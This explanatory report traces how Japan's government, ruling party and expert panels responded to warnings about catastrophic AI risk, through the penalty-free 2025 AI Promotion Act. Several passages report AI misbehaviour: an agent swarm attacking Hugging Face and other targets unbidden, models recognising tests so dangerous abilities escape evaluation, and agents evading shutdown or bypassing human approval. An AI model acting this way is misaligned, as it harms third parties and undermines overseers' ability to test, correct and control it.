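# Japan's response to warnings about advanced AI risk: government, industry and public opinion

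## What were the warnings, and who decides AI policy in Japan?

Since 2023, AI researchers, AI companies and some governments have warned that advanced AI could do very large harm to a society or to humanity, usually called catastrophic risk. Existential risk is the extreme case, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The warnings concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and American companies build most of those. Japan responded first with guidelines and diplomacy, then in May 2025 with the AI Promotion Act, which carries no penalties. In November 2026 the government outlined a plan to add penalties, and the plan was still an outline in early December.

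### The warnings, 2023 to 2026

The first warning to reach a wide public was the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, dated 22 March. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. They also wanted dedicated regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, outside audits, and liability for harm. Nearly 32,000 people have signed. The institute offers translations into French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not Japanese.

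The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In one sentence, its signatories hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories proposed no law or pause and did not explain how extinction would come about, so the statement is very thin as an argument. It is useful as evidence of who takes the possibility seriously, which is roughly what the Center for AI Safety wanted from it.

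The *International AI Safety Report* is a shared scientific assessment that governments requested at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. An interim version came out in 2024, and Bengio chaired the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than 100 experts worked on it, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including Japan, nominated members of its advisory panel. The report recommends no policies, and the panel endorses none, so the presence of a Japanese nominee suggests only that Tokyo had access to the evidence.

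Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities in reasoning and problem-solving) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), in the Thai newspaper The Nation, lists mass unemployment, loss of freedom and dignity, and the erosion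 of human control among their fears. The number of signatories grew from about 800 to almost 65,000 by the Future of Life Institute's count, and later passed 134,000. The Center for AI Safety described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies argued that AI may soon do most AI research itself, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing that process, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks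 of advanced AI* (2026) dates the request to 28 July and quotes OpenAI's reply that the world may need to pace AI's advance "at some point in the future".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the rate at which models improve. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. And in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. His plan has three steps:

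1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into principles for legislation in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejected a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei has a commercial interest, since his company sells the technology and is preparing to list its shares, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that suit it. The damage forecast is one executive's judgement, but the swarm attack actually happened, so a warning based on it deserves more weight than the one-sentence statement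 of 2023.

### Three kinds of risk

The warnings covered different dangers. Misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm, for instance to run a fraud, break into a computer network or design a pathogen. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Wider social harm can occur without either, for instance when jobs disappear or people come to rely on AI for decisions they used to make themselves.

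Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same division, which they call malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. It is better to separate those two when judging policy, because a rule against chatbots that invent facts does little about an agent that evades shutdown.

None of the three is catastrophic by definition. Misuse ranges from telephone scams to biological weapons, and a government can work hard on one while doing nothing about the other.

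A country might act on one kind of risk and not another partly because the evidence differs. Fake images and AI-assisted fraud have victims who complain to the police. By contrast, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) records that experts disagree about how plausible loss of control is, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent. This uncertainty creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave its people unprotected.

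Institutions also matter. Police already investigate fraud and the law already covers copyright, but no ministry is responsible for the risk of loss of control of AI.

The government's response also depends on what it believes it stands to lose. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), slides on the work of its AI expert panel, puts private AI investment in 2024 at about $109.1 billion in the United States and about $0.9 billion in Japan, which ranked fourteenth. Only 26.7 per cent of people in Japan had used a generative AI service, against 68.8 per cent in the United States and 81.2 per cent in China. The officials concluded that the greatest risk was "not using AI". A government that holds this view will think calls to slow down are meant for other countries. That does not fully excuse it from acting on the warnings, because a country with few frontier developers can still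 test foreign models, require incident reports and set conditions on what its ministries and power companies buy.

### Who decides in Japan

The AI Strategic Headquarters, set up by the AI Promotion Act, is the top government body for AI policy. The prime minister chairs it and every cabinet minister belongs to it. It settles the AI Basic Plan, the government's overall AI policy, before the cabinet adopts it. Ministers deliberate little at its meetings. According to the minutes from the AI Strategic Headquarters (2026), the meeting of 10 July 2026 lasted ten minutes, during which the ministers heard a presentation from Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, and approved the draft of the revised plan without changes.

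At a lower level, an AI policy unit in the Cabinet Office's science and innovation secretariat drafts the plan and the guidelines. The Cabinet Office serves the prime minister and coordinates the ministries. A council of senior officials connects the unit to the rest of the government. The AI Strategic Headquarters' *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025), the decision that created the council, makes the AI strategy minister its chair and includes officials from the National Security Secretariat, the police, the competition and privacy regulators and the Imperial Household Agency. The Cabinet Office also runs the review working group, which has discussed the revision of the AI Promotion Act since 28 October 2026.

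Two ministries hold much of the practical expertise. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry handles industrial policy, including chips and support for companies that build AI models. An agency under it houses the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), which assesses the safety of AI systems. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications oversees telecommunications and local government. At the July meeting, its minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said the ministry's tasks included work on the supply of good Japanese-language training data, the technical ability to evaluate AI models, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

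The policy groups of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) count for more than party committees do in many countries, because the party customarily examines government bills before the cabinet submits them. A project team in its digital policy headquarters wrote the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), the party's first AI white paper. The draft is dated 30 March 2023, eight days after the open letter calling for a pause. It describes models like the one behind ChatGPT as a possible trigger for new economic growth and calls for a new national strategy. A successor group produced the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), subtitled "structural transformation into an AI-driven nation", in May 2026. White papers are not binding, but they are a good early sign of what the party will accept.

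Expert panels advise the government. The first, the AI Strategy Council, began meeting in May 2023 under Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. The Cabinet Office's membership list, *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*, has eight names. It also lists the ministers taking part, including Sanae Takaichi, who was then in charge of science and technology policy and has been prime minister since October 2025. *新たなＡＩの検討体制*, a chart from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, shows that the council's conclusions were to go into the government's innovation strategy, its annual economic policy and its position in international rule-making.

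The panel that now advises the government under the AI Promotion Act has sixteen members. They include all eight members of the old council, who have advised the government on AI since 2023, and Matsuo chairs this panel too. Seven of the sixteen come from companies that build or sell AI, among them Sony, NEC and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, and one is the head of Japan AISI.

The Diet, Japan's parliament, makes the country's laws and passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The AI Basic Plan needs only a cabinet decision, and ministries can issue guidelines on their own authority. So ministers can change guidance within weeks, but they cannot create a penalty without a vote in the Diet.

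### Requests without penalties

Japan has responded to AI mostly with soft law, meaning guidelines and voluntary commitments that carry no legal penalty. A related tool is administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*), in which officials ask a particular business or person to do or stop doing something. Compliance is voluntary under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, and officials may not punish anyone who declines.

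In the spring of 2020, for example, prefectural governors asked restaurants and bars to close early because of Covid-19. There was no fine for staying open, but a great many owners complied, partly because neighbours and customers expected it and partly because governors paid those who cooperated. In February 2021 the Diet added fines for businesses that defied a formal order.

The AI Promotion Act relies on the same habit. It obliges businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets the state investigate, guide and advise them, but it sets no fines for noncompliance. Such guidance works best on companies that have to keep dealing with the same officials, and it is much less certain to work on a developer in San Francisco.

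### Telling a response to catastrophic risk from other measures

A measure can have "safety" in its title and have nothing to do with catastrophe. Its drafters may have been dealing with copyright, disinformation, cyberattacks or the fear of falling behind economically. The question for each Japanese measure is therefore what harm its drafters had in mind. Naming loss of control or CBRNE threats (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) is a good sign that they meant to prevent a catastrophe, and so is putting duties specifically on the developers of the most capable models rather than on everyone who uses AI.

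Cyberattacks are hard to classify because they range from ransom demands against a single firm, which are crime, to attacks that shut down power and payments across the country, which might well be catastrophes. A cyber measure passes the test only if its drafters planned for an attack on that larger scale, or for an AI system that attacks without instructions.

Two official lists of AI risks from 2025 show the government's position before the events of 2026. One is in the Cabinet Office's November slides. The other is in *日本の最新の科学技術政策* (Kiuchi, 2025), a July presentation on Japan's science policy by Minoru Kiuchi, then the science and technology minister.

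| Kind of risk | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Kiuchi, July 2025 | Cabinet Office, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Crime, manipulation, cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons | Crime, cyberattack, disinformation | Crime, disinformation, cybersecurity |
| Malfunction | Unreliability, loss of control | None listed | Misjudgement, invented facts |
| Wider social harm | Jobs, human autonomy | Jobs, education, copyright, leaks of confidential or personal data | Jobs, discrimination, over-dependence, privacy and property rights |

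Neither Japanese list includes loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. Slides have little room, so the omission is weak evidence of what officials knew, but better evidence of what they thought worth telling an audience. The 2025 edition of the international report also covered privacy and copyright, so these concerns were not unique to Japan. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on frontier AI. At the Headquarters meeting of July 2026, Hayashi named two risks that needed a proper response: excessive dependence on foreign generative AI, and cyberattack. The first is mainly a worry about economic and national independence, while the second could count as either an advanced AI risk or a more ordinary one.

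## How did the government respond to the first warnings, in 2023 and 2024?

Japan's politicians responded quickly to ChatGPT, but mostly saw it as an economic opportunity. Over the next two years, the government listed the risks, issued guidelines for business and began studying possible legislation. A small group of lawyers working with the ruling party also wrote a plan to regulate frontier AI with penalties, but the government did not adopt the plan.

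### The LDP's white paper and Sam Altman's visit

The LDP set up its AI project team, led by the lawmaker Masaaki Taira, on 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The team had drafted its first white paper by the end of March. A year later, the team's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) described that first paper as the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI.

The 2023 white paper is mainly a plan for growth. The team wanted one body to direct AI policy, shared computing power, more Japanese-language training data, and AI in the ministries, where it might draft ministers' answers to questions in the Diet, for example. About two of the paper's fourteen pages discuss the dangers of AI.

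The team's priorities are clearest in its discussion of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. It noted that models improve dramatically somewhere between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, and concluded that Japan needed more computers. The European Union soon set a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, and the United States one of 10²⁶, to identify models that needed extra oversight.

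The team asked the government to consider legislation, among other options, for three groups of serious risk that other governments were thinking of regulating: harm to human rights, health or safety; threats to national security, including military use and cyberattacks; and interference in democratic politics. It did not mention loss of control. Much of its argument was about markets. It said the Japanese AI market could end up isolated if Japan's rules differed too much from Western ones.

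Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo on 10 April 2023 and afterwards told reporters that OpenAI was thinking of opening an office in Japan. The same day he spoke to the LDP team about the use of ChatGPT and other AI, according to the team's record. Seven weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. If he gave the same warning in Tokyo, it had no visible effect on the list of risks that the government's advisers drew up in May.

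### The AI Strategy Council's seven risks

The AI Strategy Council first met on 11 May. Kishida told its members that AI had both potential and risks and that the government had to deal properly with both, according to Jiji Press's *AI戦略会議が初会合* (2023). Slides from the Cabinet Office gave the members examples of the risks, including a chatbot that explains how to make weapons, more sophisticated cyberattacks, and fake images that cause confusion in society.

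The council finished its first list of issues, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), on 26 May. The members named seven risks, which did not include loss of control: leaks of confidential or personal information, easier and more sophisticated crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, the use of AI for schoolwork, copyright infringement, and unemployment.

The members knew of the warnings, since their annex on debates abroad ends with the open letter that called for a pause. They also wrote that they had broadly covered the risks conceivable at the time, so their omission of loss of control is better evidence of their views than an omission from a set of slides would be. They may have thought it too distant. For risks that might arise later, they recommended only that the government monitor them with experts' help and take an active part in international discussions.

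The closest they came to discussing a catastrophic risk was a sentence on chatbots that explain how to make weapons. They listed this under crime, next to instructions for making illegal drugs. They proposed relying on existing law, such as the statute on weapons manufacture, and taking further measures if that proved insufficient. They also recommended research on ways to stop AI from giving such answers. Relying on criminal law is reasonable for a homemade gun but gives weak protection against a biological weapon, because the police might learn of the crime only after many people had died.

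The document's tone is hopeful. It opens with a visually impaired parent who can at last follow the letters their child brings home from school. The members described Doraemon and Astro Boy, the friendly robots of Japanese comics, as an intangible asset for a country that would be living with AI. They wanted "guardrails" without excessive regulation. They also considered failing to use AI a risk in itself, partly because Japan already had a digital trade deficit of about 4 trillion yen. Officials were still making that argument in 2025.

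### The AI Guidelines for Business

The government first responded with guidance. The two ministries that share responsibility for AI already had three sets of guidelines between them, dating from 2017 to 2022 (Iino 2024, *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*). In April 2024 they combined these into the AI Guidelines for Business.

The guidelines address developers, who build and train AI systems; providers, who put the systems into products and services; and organisations that use AI in their work, including local governments. They do not cover private individuals. The AI Strategy Team, a group of officials from several ministries, summarised the guidelines in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024). All three groups should observe ten principles: human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. Each group also has its own tasks. For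 businesses that deal with the most advanced systems, the ministries added expectations from the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 effort that Japan began in 2023. These expectations are the part most relevant to catastrophic risk, since the ten principles apply equally to ordinary systems such as a shop's chatbot.

The ministries set goals, which are voluntary, and left each business to decide how to reach them. The AI Strategy Team justified this approach by saying that legislation would lag behind the technology, that detailed rules might discourage innovation, and that Japan needed AI to make up for its shrinking workforce.

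At a government meeting in August 2024, one expert described explaining the guidelines to foreign companies, which turned their attention to another subject once they heard that there was no penalty. The expert said that the major companies did comply, but still thought it important for Japan to be able to compel disclosure. The minutes, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), do not name the speaker.

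The ministries meant to keep updating the guidelines and published version 1.1 in March 2025. Their next revision covered AI agents and "physical AI" (AI in robots and self-driving vehicles). According to the ministries' paper on the update, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), their advisers had pointed out that both were spreading and that more cases of harm were coming to light. The Japan News' *AI Agents Should Consult Humans, Say New Rules from Japanese Govt* (2026) reports that the February 2026 draft defined both kinds of AI for the first time and asked businesses to build systems that leave decisions to humans. Under the draft, for instance, a company that sells through an AI system should get the customer's consent before selling an expensive item. The ministries published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026), and the guidelines still carry no penalties.

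The example of the expensive item suggests that the drafters were thinking more about consumer protection than loss of control. Making an agent wait for a person's approval is a basic precaution against both consumer harm and loss of control, but it works only if the agent cannot bypass the approval step. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face suggests that developers need stronger controls than a request for consent.

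### The 2024 draft law on frontier AI

While the ministries were finishing the first version of the guidelines, five volunteers from the LDP project team's working group wrote a much firmer proposal, which they presented to the team on 16 February 2024. Four of the volunteers were practising lawyers, including Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, and the fifth was Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University. Their draft, provisionally titled "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI", is a set of slides outlining a law, with no finished clauses.

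The authors argued that the European Union, the United States and China were all moving towards binding rules for frontier AI, and that Japan would be exposed if it alone had none. They gave two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a service in Japan, and the government cannot assess the risk because it knows nothing about the model's design, training data or security. In the other, something goes wrong with an American or European model. The developer deals first with the authorities that have legal powers over it, so the Japanese government learns what happened later and in less detail, while the damage spreads.

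The second scenario is more persuasive because it assumes only that a company will answer first to the regulator that can punish it. It does not require a hostile country or a particular theory of how AI might fail. Both scenarios are about access to information, and the authors did not discuss loss of control.

Under the draft, the government would designate developers of foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) above a certain size or with certain uses. It was not meant to catch small models or start-ups, according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024). Designated developers would have to set up arrangements to:

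1. test AI in especially high-risk areas, using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks with other companies and with government;
3. invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
4. have third parties look for vulnerabilities and report them;
5. tell users when they are dealing with generative AI;
6. publish what their models can do and where their limits lie;
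7. promote research on the risks of AI to society.

This list comes from promises that fifteen AI companies made voluntarily to the American government in 2023. The American text names biological and cyber risks as subjects for testing. The Japanese duty refers only to "especially high-risk" areas, so someone else would have had to decide whether that included biological weapons.

Under the paper's proposal, the state would define duties in general terms and leave the detailed standards largely to companies or trade associations, an arrangement known as co-regulation. Engineers can update a standard faster than the Diet can amend a law, but co-regulation also lets companies influence how strict their own tests are. The paper left open whether other interested parties should have a say in the standards.

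The draft was stricter about supervision. Developers would report regularly to the government or to a body such as Japan AISI, which the government founded that month. Officials would review the reports, publish their findings and, in some cases, require corrections. After a breach or an incident, officials could demand information and inspect premises.

Behind all this stood financial and criminal penalties, with the amounts still to be settled. On one slide the penalties are for breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order. That is an indirect penalty, which punishes a company for ignoring the authorities and not for the way it built its model. The summary slide refers more broadly to breaches of "duties and orders", so the authors had perhaps not decided how far punishment should go. Much else was open too:

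- how to measure a model's size and purpose;
- whether developers should have to notify the government before it designated them;
- whether the law should cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

Even so, this specifically addressed frontier AI, as the guidelines mostly did not, by putting duties on the developers of the most powerful models. It is the forerunner of the November 2026 plan to add penalties to the AI Promotion Act.

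### Who backed the draft, and why it stalled

The draft began as a private proposal but had support in the party. Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* cited a Nikkei report that the LDP would ask the government for a law that year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI. Nikkei gave disinformation and rights infringement as the reasons.

The project team adopted a milder version in its white paper of April 2024. The team asked the government to create a minimal legal framework for AI models that carry extremely large risks, taking the draft's ideas into account. It attached an outline of the draft. Voluntary action under the guidelines would remain the normal approach. The team promised in the white paper's subtitle to make Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country".

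This time the team did mention loss of control, in a single sentence. It noted that experts around the world were already warning that humans might become unable to control artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a very wide range of intellectual work), with destructive results. Yoshua Bengio had spoken to the team on 7 March, five weeks before it published the paper, and may well have contributed to the change. In the paragraph after the warning, the team insisted that worries about risk must not make people hesitate to use or develop AI.

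In May the AI Strategy Team set out the government's own thinking. It mentioned loss of control in one sentence, under "other risks" and after job losses, noting that some academics warned AI might escape human management, disobey instructions or attack people. The officials thought it worth considering whether Japan needed a law, on top of the guidelines, for developers of high-impact models. They discussed co-regulation, disclosure duties and the need to cover foreign companies. They also recorded the objections that compliance would cost money, that companies might become too cautious, and that Japan would find it hard to enforce its rules on developers abroad.

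The government seems never to have explained publicly why it did not take up the draft, but the record suggests some likely reasons. The draft was far from ready for the Diet, since it left open which models it covered and how large the fines would be. Officials had not yet decided that Japan needed such a law, and in July 2024 they created a panel to study the question, which gave them a reason to wait.

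### The panel on legislation

The new panel, the AI legislation study group (AI制度研究会), worked under the AI Strategy Council, and Yutaka Matsuo chaired both. The head of Japan AISI was his deputy. Other members came from universities, law firms, consumer advice and companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Ikegai and Tonomura, who had helped write the draft law, sat on the panel, and Okada, who had also worked on it, belonged to the parent council. Their ideas therefore stayed in the discussion, but were now among many others.

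The first meeting, held jointly with the council on 2 August 2024, lasted forty minutes. Kishida said it was in effect the start of the debate on AI regulation, including whether Japan needed a law at all. He gave the members four principles: combine safety with innovation, keep the rules flexible, make them compatible with other countries' rules, and make sure the government buys and uses AI properly. Takaichi, then the science minister, told them that many people in Japan and elsewhere had said in several surveys that they wanted some regulation of AI.

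Several members urged restraint, though not all of them opposed a law. One warned that developers would have no reason to work in Japan if its rules were stricter than America's. Another thought new legislation should be modest, but suggested that the state monitor developers, who would report regularly on how they managed risk and immediately after a serious incident. This proposal was close to the core of the February draft.

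Members mostly described dangers that were already visible, such as investment scams and unfair screening of job applicants. They also cited the case of a young man with no technical background whom police had arrested that May on suspicion of making ransomware with generative AI. Nobody raised loss of control by name. The closest anyone came was after the ministers had left, when one speaker said nobody could predict the risks of artificial general intelligence and suggested giving any law an expiry date or a clause requiring regular review.

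By the end of the year the panel had met six times, heard from fifteen researchers, companies and other witnesses, and drafted an interim report. It completed the report in February 2025, after public consultation.

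## Why did Japan's 2025 AI law carry no penalties?

The panel concluded that Japan needed an AI law, but mainly to organise the government's own work and to ask companies for information. The Diet passed such a law, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. Officials said they left out penalties mainly because Japan was behind in AI and they feared that strict rules would set it back further. That explains why they did not want to burden the many businesses that use AI, but it explains less well why they put no penalties on the few foreign companies that build frontier AI.

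### The panel's reasoning

The panel and its parent council adopted an interim report (*中間とりまとめ*) on 4 February 2025 that compared the kinds of rule open to Japan. They wrote that a law with penalties lets the state compel companies but can hold back the industry it covers, and that it takes time to draft because it must make clear exactly what it forbids. Guidelines can change quickly but depend on companies' willingness to follow them. They also saw merit in a law that states duties without penalties, because they thought that writing a duty into law would by itself have some effect on companies in Japan and abroad.

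They concluded that legal regulation should cover only matters where "自主的な努力による対応が期待できない" (voluntary efforts cannot be expected to deal with them). They also said that even then, officials should start with the field's existing laws, such as those on medical devices.

One of the members' arguments was that Japanese companies are generally so careful to obey the law that a new rule might make them hesitate more than necessary over research and new services. That may well be true of a Japanese bank or hospital, but it applies much less to a developer in California. The members themselves noted that foreign companies provide most of the generative AI used in Japan. They wanted the law to cover those companies too, partly because exempting them would put Japanese competitors at a disadvantage.

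The panel had evidence that few people in Japan used generative AI and that many were uneasy about AI. In 2023 only 9.1 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI, against 56.3 per cent in China and 46.3 per cent in the United States. In an international survey, only 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest figure among seventeen countries, and 77 per cent thought AI needed regulation. The panel concluded that the government should promote AI and reassure the public at the same time. Someone who gave more weight to the 77 per cent could have used the same figures to argue for a stricter law.

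### Loss of control and weapons in the interim report

The members considered loss of control only in a table that matches fourteen examples of AI risk with the laws that apply to each. The last example is artificial general intelligence that humans can no longer control, which could cause social disorder. It is the only risk for which the members entered "なし" (none) under applicable laws.

They did not propose a way to fill the gap. Their own rule called for asking next whether voluntary efforts could deal with the risk, and the report shows no sign that they did. They came closest in a passage on systemic risk, where they imagined society relying on many connected AI systems that then behaved unexpectedly, and wrote that it was important to respond appropriately.

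The members gave slightly more attention to weapons, noting that people might use AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to carry out cyberattacks. They left both dangers to the ministries concerned, which were to consider what further measures Japan needed. The main public study of AI legislation therefore contained no plan for dealing with AI misuse involving such weapons. Security ministries were already studying AI separately, so the government may have been addressing the problem elsewhere.

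The panel's rule also suits frequent harms such as fraud better than catastrophic risks. Officials can see from a steady supply of fraud cases whether voluntary measures are working, but the first clear proof that those measures have failed to prevent a catastrophe might be the catastrophe itself. As a partial answer, the members wanted the government to investigate how companies develop and use AI so that it could notice trouble early, though this would depend on companies choosing to answer.

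### From report to bill

The government received 4,557 comments on the draft report between 27 December 2024 and 23 January 2025. About 2,000 individuals sent more than 4,000 of them, and roughly three-quarters of the individuals' comments were about matters such as disinformation and regulation. Thirty-eight companies and other organisations sent about 340. In many of these, they asked the government to avoid excessive investigations or certification and to keep Japan's rules consistent with those abroad. According to the minutes of the panel's last meeting, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), officials made several additions but told the members the substance was unchanged.

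At that meeting one member said the state's duty to protect life and property could outweigh short-term innovation. Another, speaking for business, supported the report. *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) records much the same division in December. A member concerned with consumer protection had asked for strict legal rules against AI-assisted fraud, while a member speaking for industry had praised the draft for being considerate towards companies. Matsuo, the chair, said Japan was not simply choosing soft law over hard law, because the state would gain some authority to investigate.

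Officials had settled the general character of the bill before the panel published its draft. In November 2024 the Cabinet Office prepared a briefing, *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2024), for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks the government's bills. In it, officials described the bill as "specialised" (特化した) in promoting the development and use of AI. Its table of contents has headings for basic measures, a national strategy and a headquarters, but none for penalties. The panel had been meeting since August, so officials may have been following its discussions. Still, requests for penalties in the January consultation probably came too late.

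Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, who had succeeded Kishida, told his ministers on 26 December to send the Diet a bill soon. The cabinet submitted it on 28 February 2025.

### What the AI Promotion Act does

The purpose of the 28-article Act, according to the government's translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy by promoting AI. The purpose clause does not mention safety. The basic principles in Article 3 do include risk, with crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples. The same article describes AI as important to national security, and gives this as a reason for keeping the ability to develop it in Japan.

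The provisions that matter most for AI risk are these:

| Provision | What it does |
|---|---|
| Article 7 | Requires businesses to cooperate with government measures on AI |
| Article 13 | Tells the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms |
| Article 16 | Tells the government to gather information, analyse harmful cases, and give guidance and advice |
| Article 18 | Requires an AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopts |
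| Articles 19–28 | Create the AI Strategic Headquarters and set out its powers |
| Supplementary Article 2 | Requires the government to review the Act and make any changes it finds necessary |

Article 7 covers anyone who develops or provides AI products and services, or who uses AI in business. They should "endeavor" to use AI actively, but they "must cooperate" (協力しなければならない) with government measures. This duty to cooperate is stronger than that of citizens and research institutes, who need only endeavor to do so. According to the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), in *日本の AI 法制*, Article 7 is in substance the only provision addressed to companies. It makes no distinction by size or capability, so a small shop that uses a chatbot has the same duty as OpenAI. The panel had also suggested considering a rule that clearly covered foreign businesses, but the Act does not mention them.

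Officials' main tool is Article 16, under which they are to follow AI developments at home and abroad and analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights. They can guide and advise companies based on what they learn. The article focuses on harm that has already occurred, but it also allows "other research and studies", a phrase probably broad enough to let officials ask a developer about a dangerous capability before anyone is hurt.

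The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the non-binding Article 13 guidelines on 19 December 2025. An outline in the Cabinet Office's November slides has separate advice for businesses and researchers, public bodies, and citizens. It covers familiar principles such as fairness, safety, privacy and transparency, as well as the need to match precautions to the level of risk.

Under Article 25, the AI Strategic Headquarters may request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public agencies. It may ask anyone else for cooperation only when it considers this particularly necessary, and the article provides no way to enforce such a request.

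The review clause requires the government to consider international trends and social and economic change, but sets no deadline for a review. According to One Asia Lawyers Group, the cabinet promised in its revised AI Basic Plan of July 2026 to keep Japan's AI rules, including the Act, under active and constant review.

### If a company refused to answer

Suppose officials learn that a foreign model may help its users attack power companies, and they ask the developer for its test results. If the developer declines, it has arguably broken its duty to cooperate under Article 7, but the Act does not let officials fine it, enter its offices, order it to hand over the results or stop it from offering the model in Japan. They can ask again, offer advice, or have the AI Strategic Headquarters ask.

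Officials might also name companies publicly. Yeni Şafak's *Japan passes AI law targeting misuse risks* (2025), a report based on Japanese coverage, describes a power to name companies linked to criminal uses of AI. Article 16 does not mention naming, but officials could presumably rely on its references to providing information and to "other necessary measures". Bad publicity can hurt a company that sells to Japanese banks and ministries. But naming a company to punish it for declining guidance could breach the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids officials to penalise such a refusal.

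Other laws still apply. Police can investigate someone who uses a model to write a virus, and the privacy regulator can act on misuse of personal data. The government can also refuse to buy a product. None of these powers would necessarily give officials the test results they would need to judge the danger.

### The Diet debate

When the upper house's cabinet committee approved the bill on 27 May 2025, it attached a twenty-point resolution on how the government should apply the law. Such resolutions express the Diet's wishes but are not legally binding. In point 14, the committee asked the government to study effective measures for dealing with foreign companies and with businesses that do not follow guidance. But in point 13, it asked officials not to impose excessive burdens or demand too much disclosure.

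The committee also asked the government to consider regulation graded by risk if new dangers appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. The first point of its resolution calls for research on alignment, which aims to make AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The lower house's cabinet committee had made the same request in its own resolution (2025). This request is the closest either resolution comes to addressing loss of control, although alignment research also deals with more ordinary faults.

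The bill had broad support. The LDP, its partner Komeito and two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democrats and Nippon Ishin, voted for it in the lower house committee on 18 April, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025). The full lower house passed it on 24 April, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes, and the upper house on 28 May. The Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against it.

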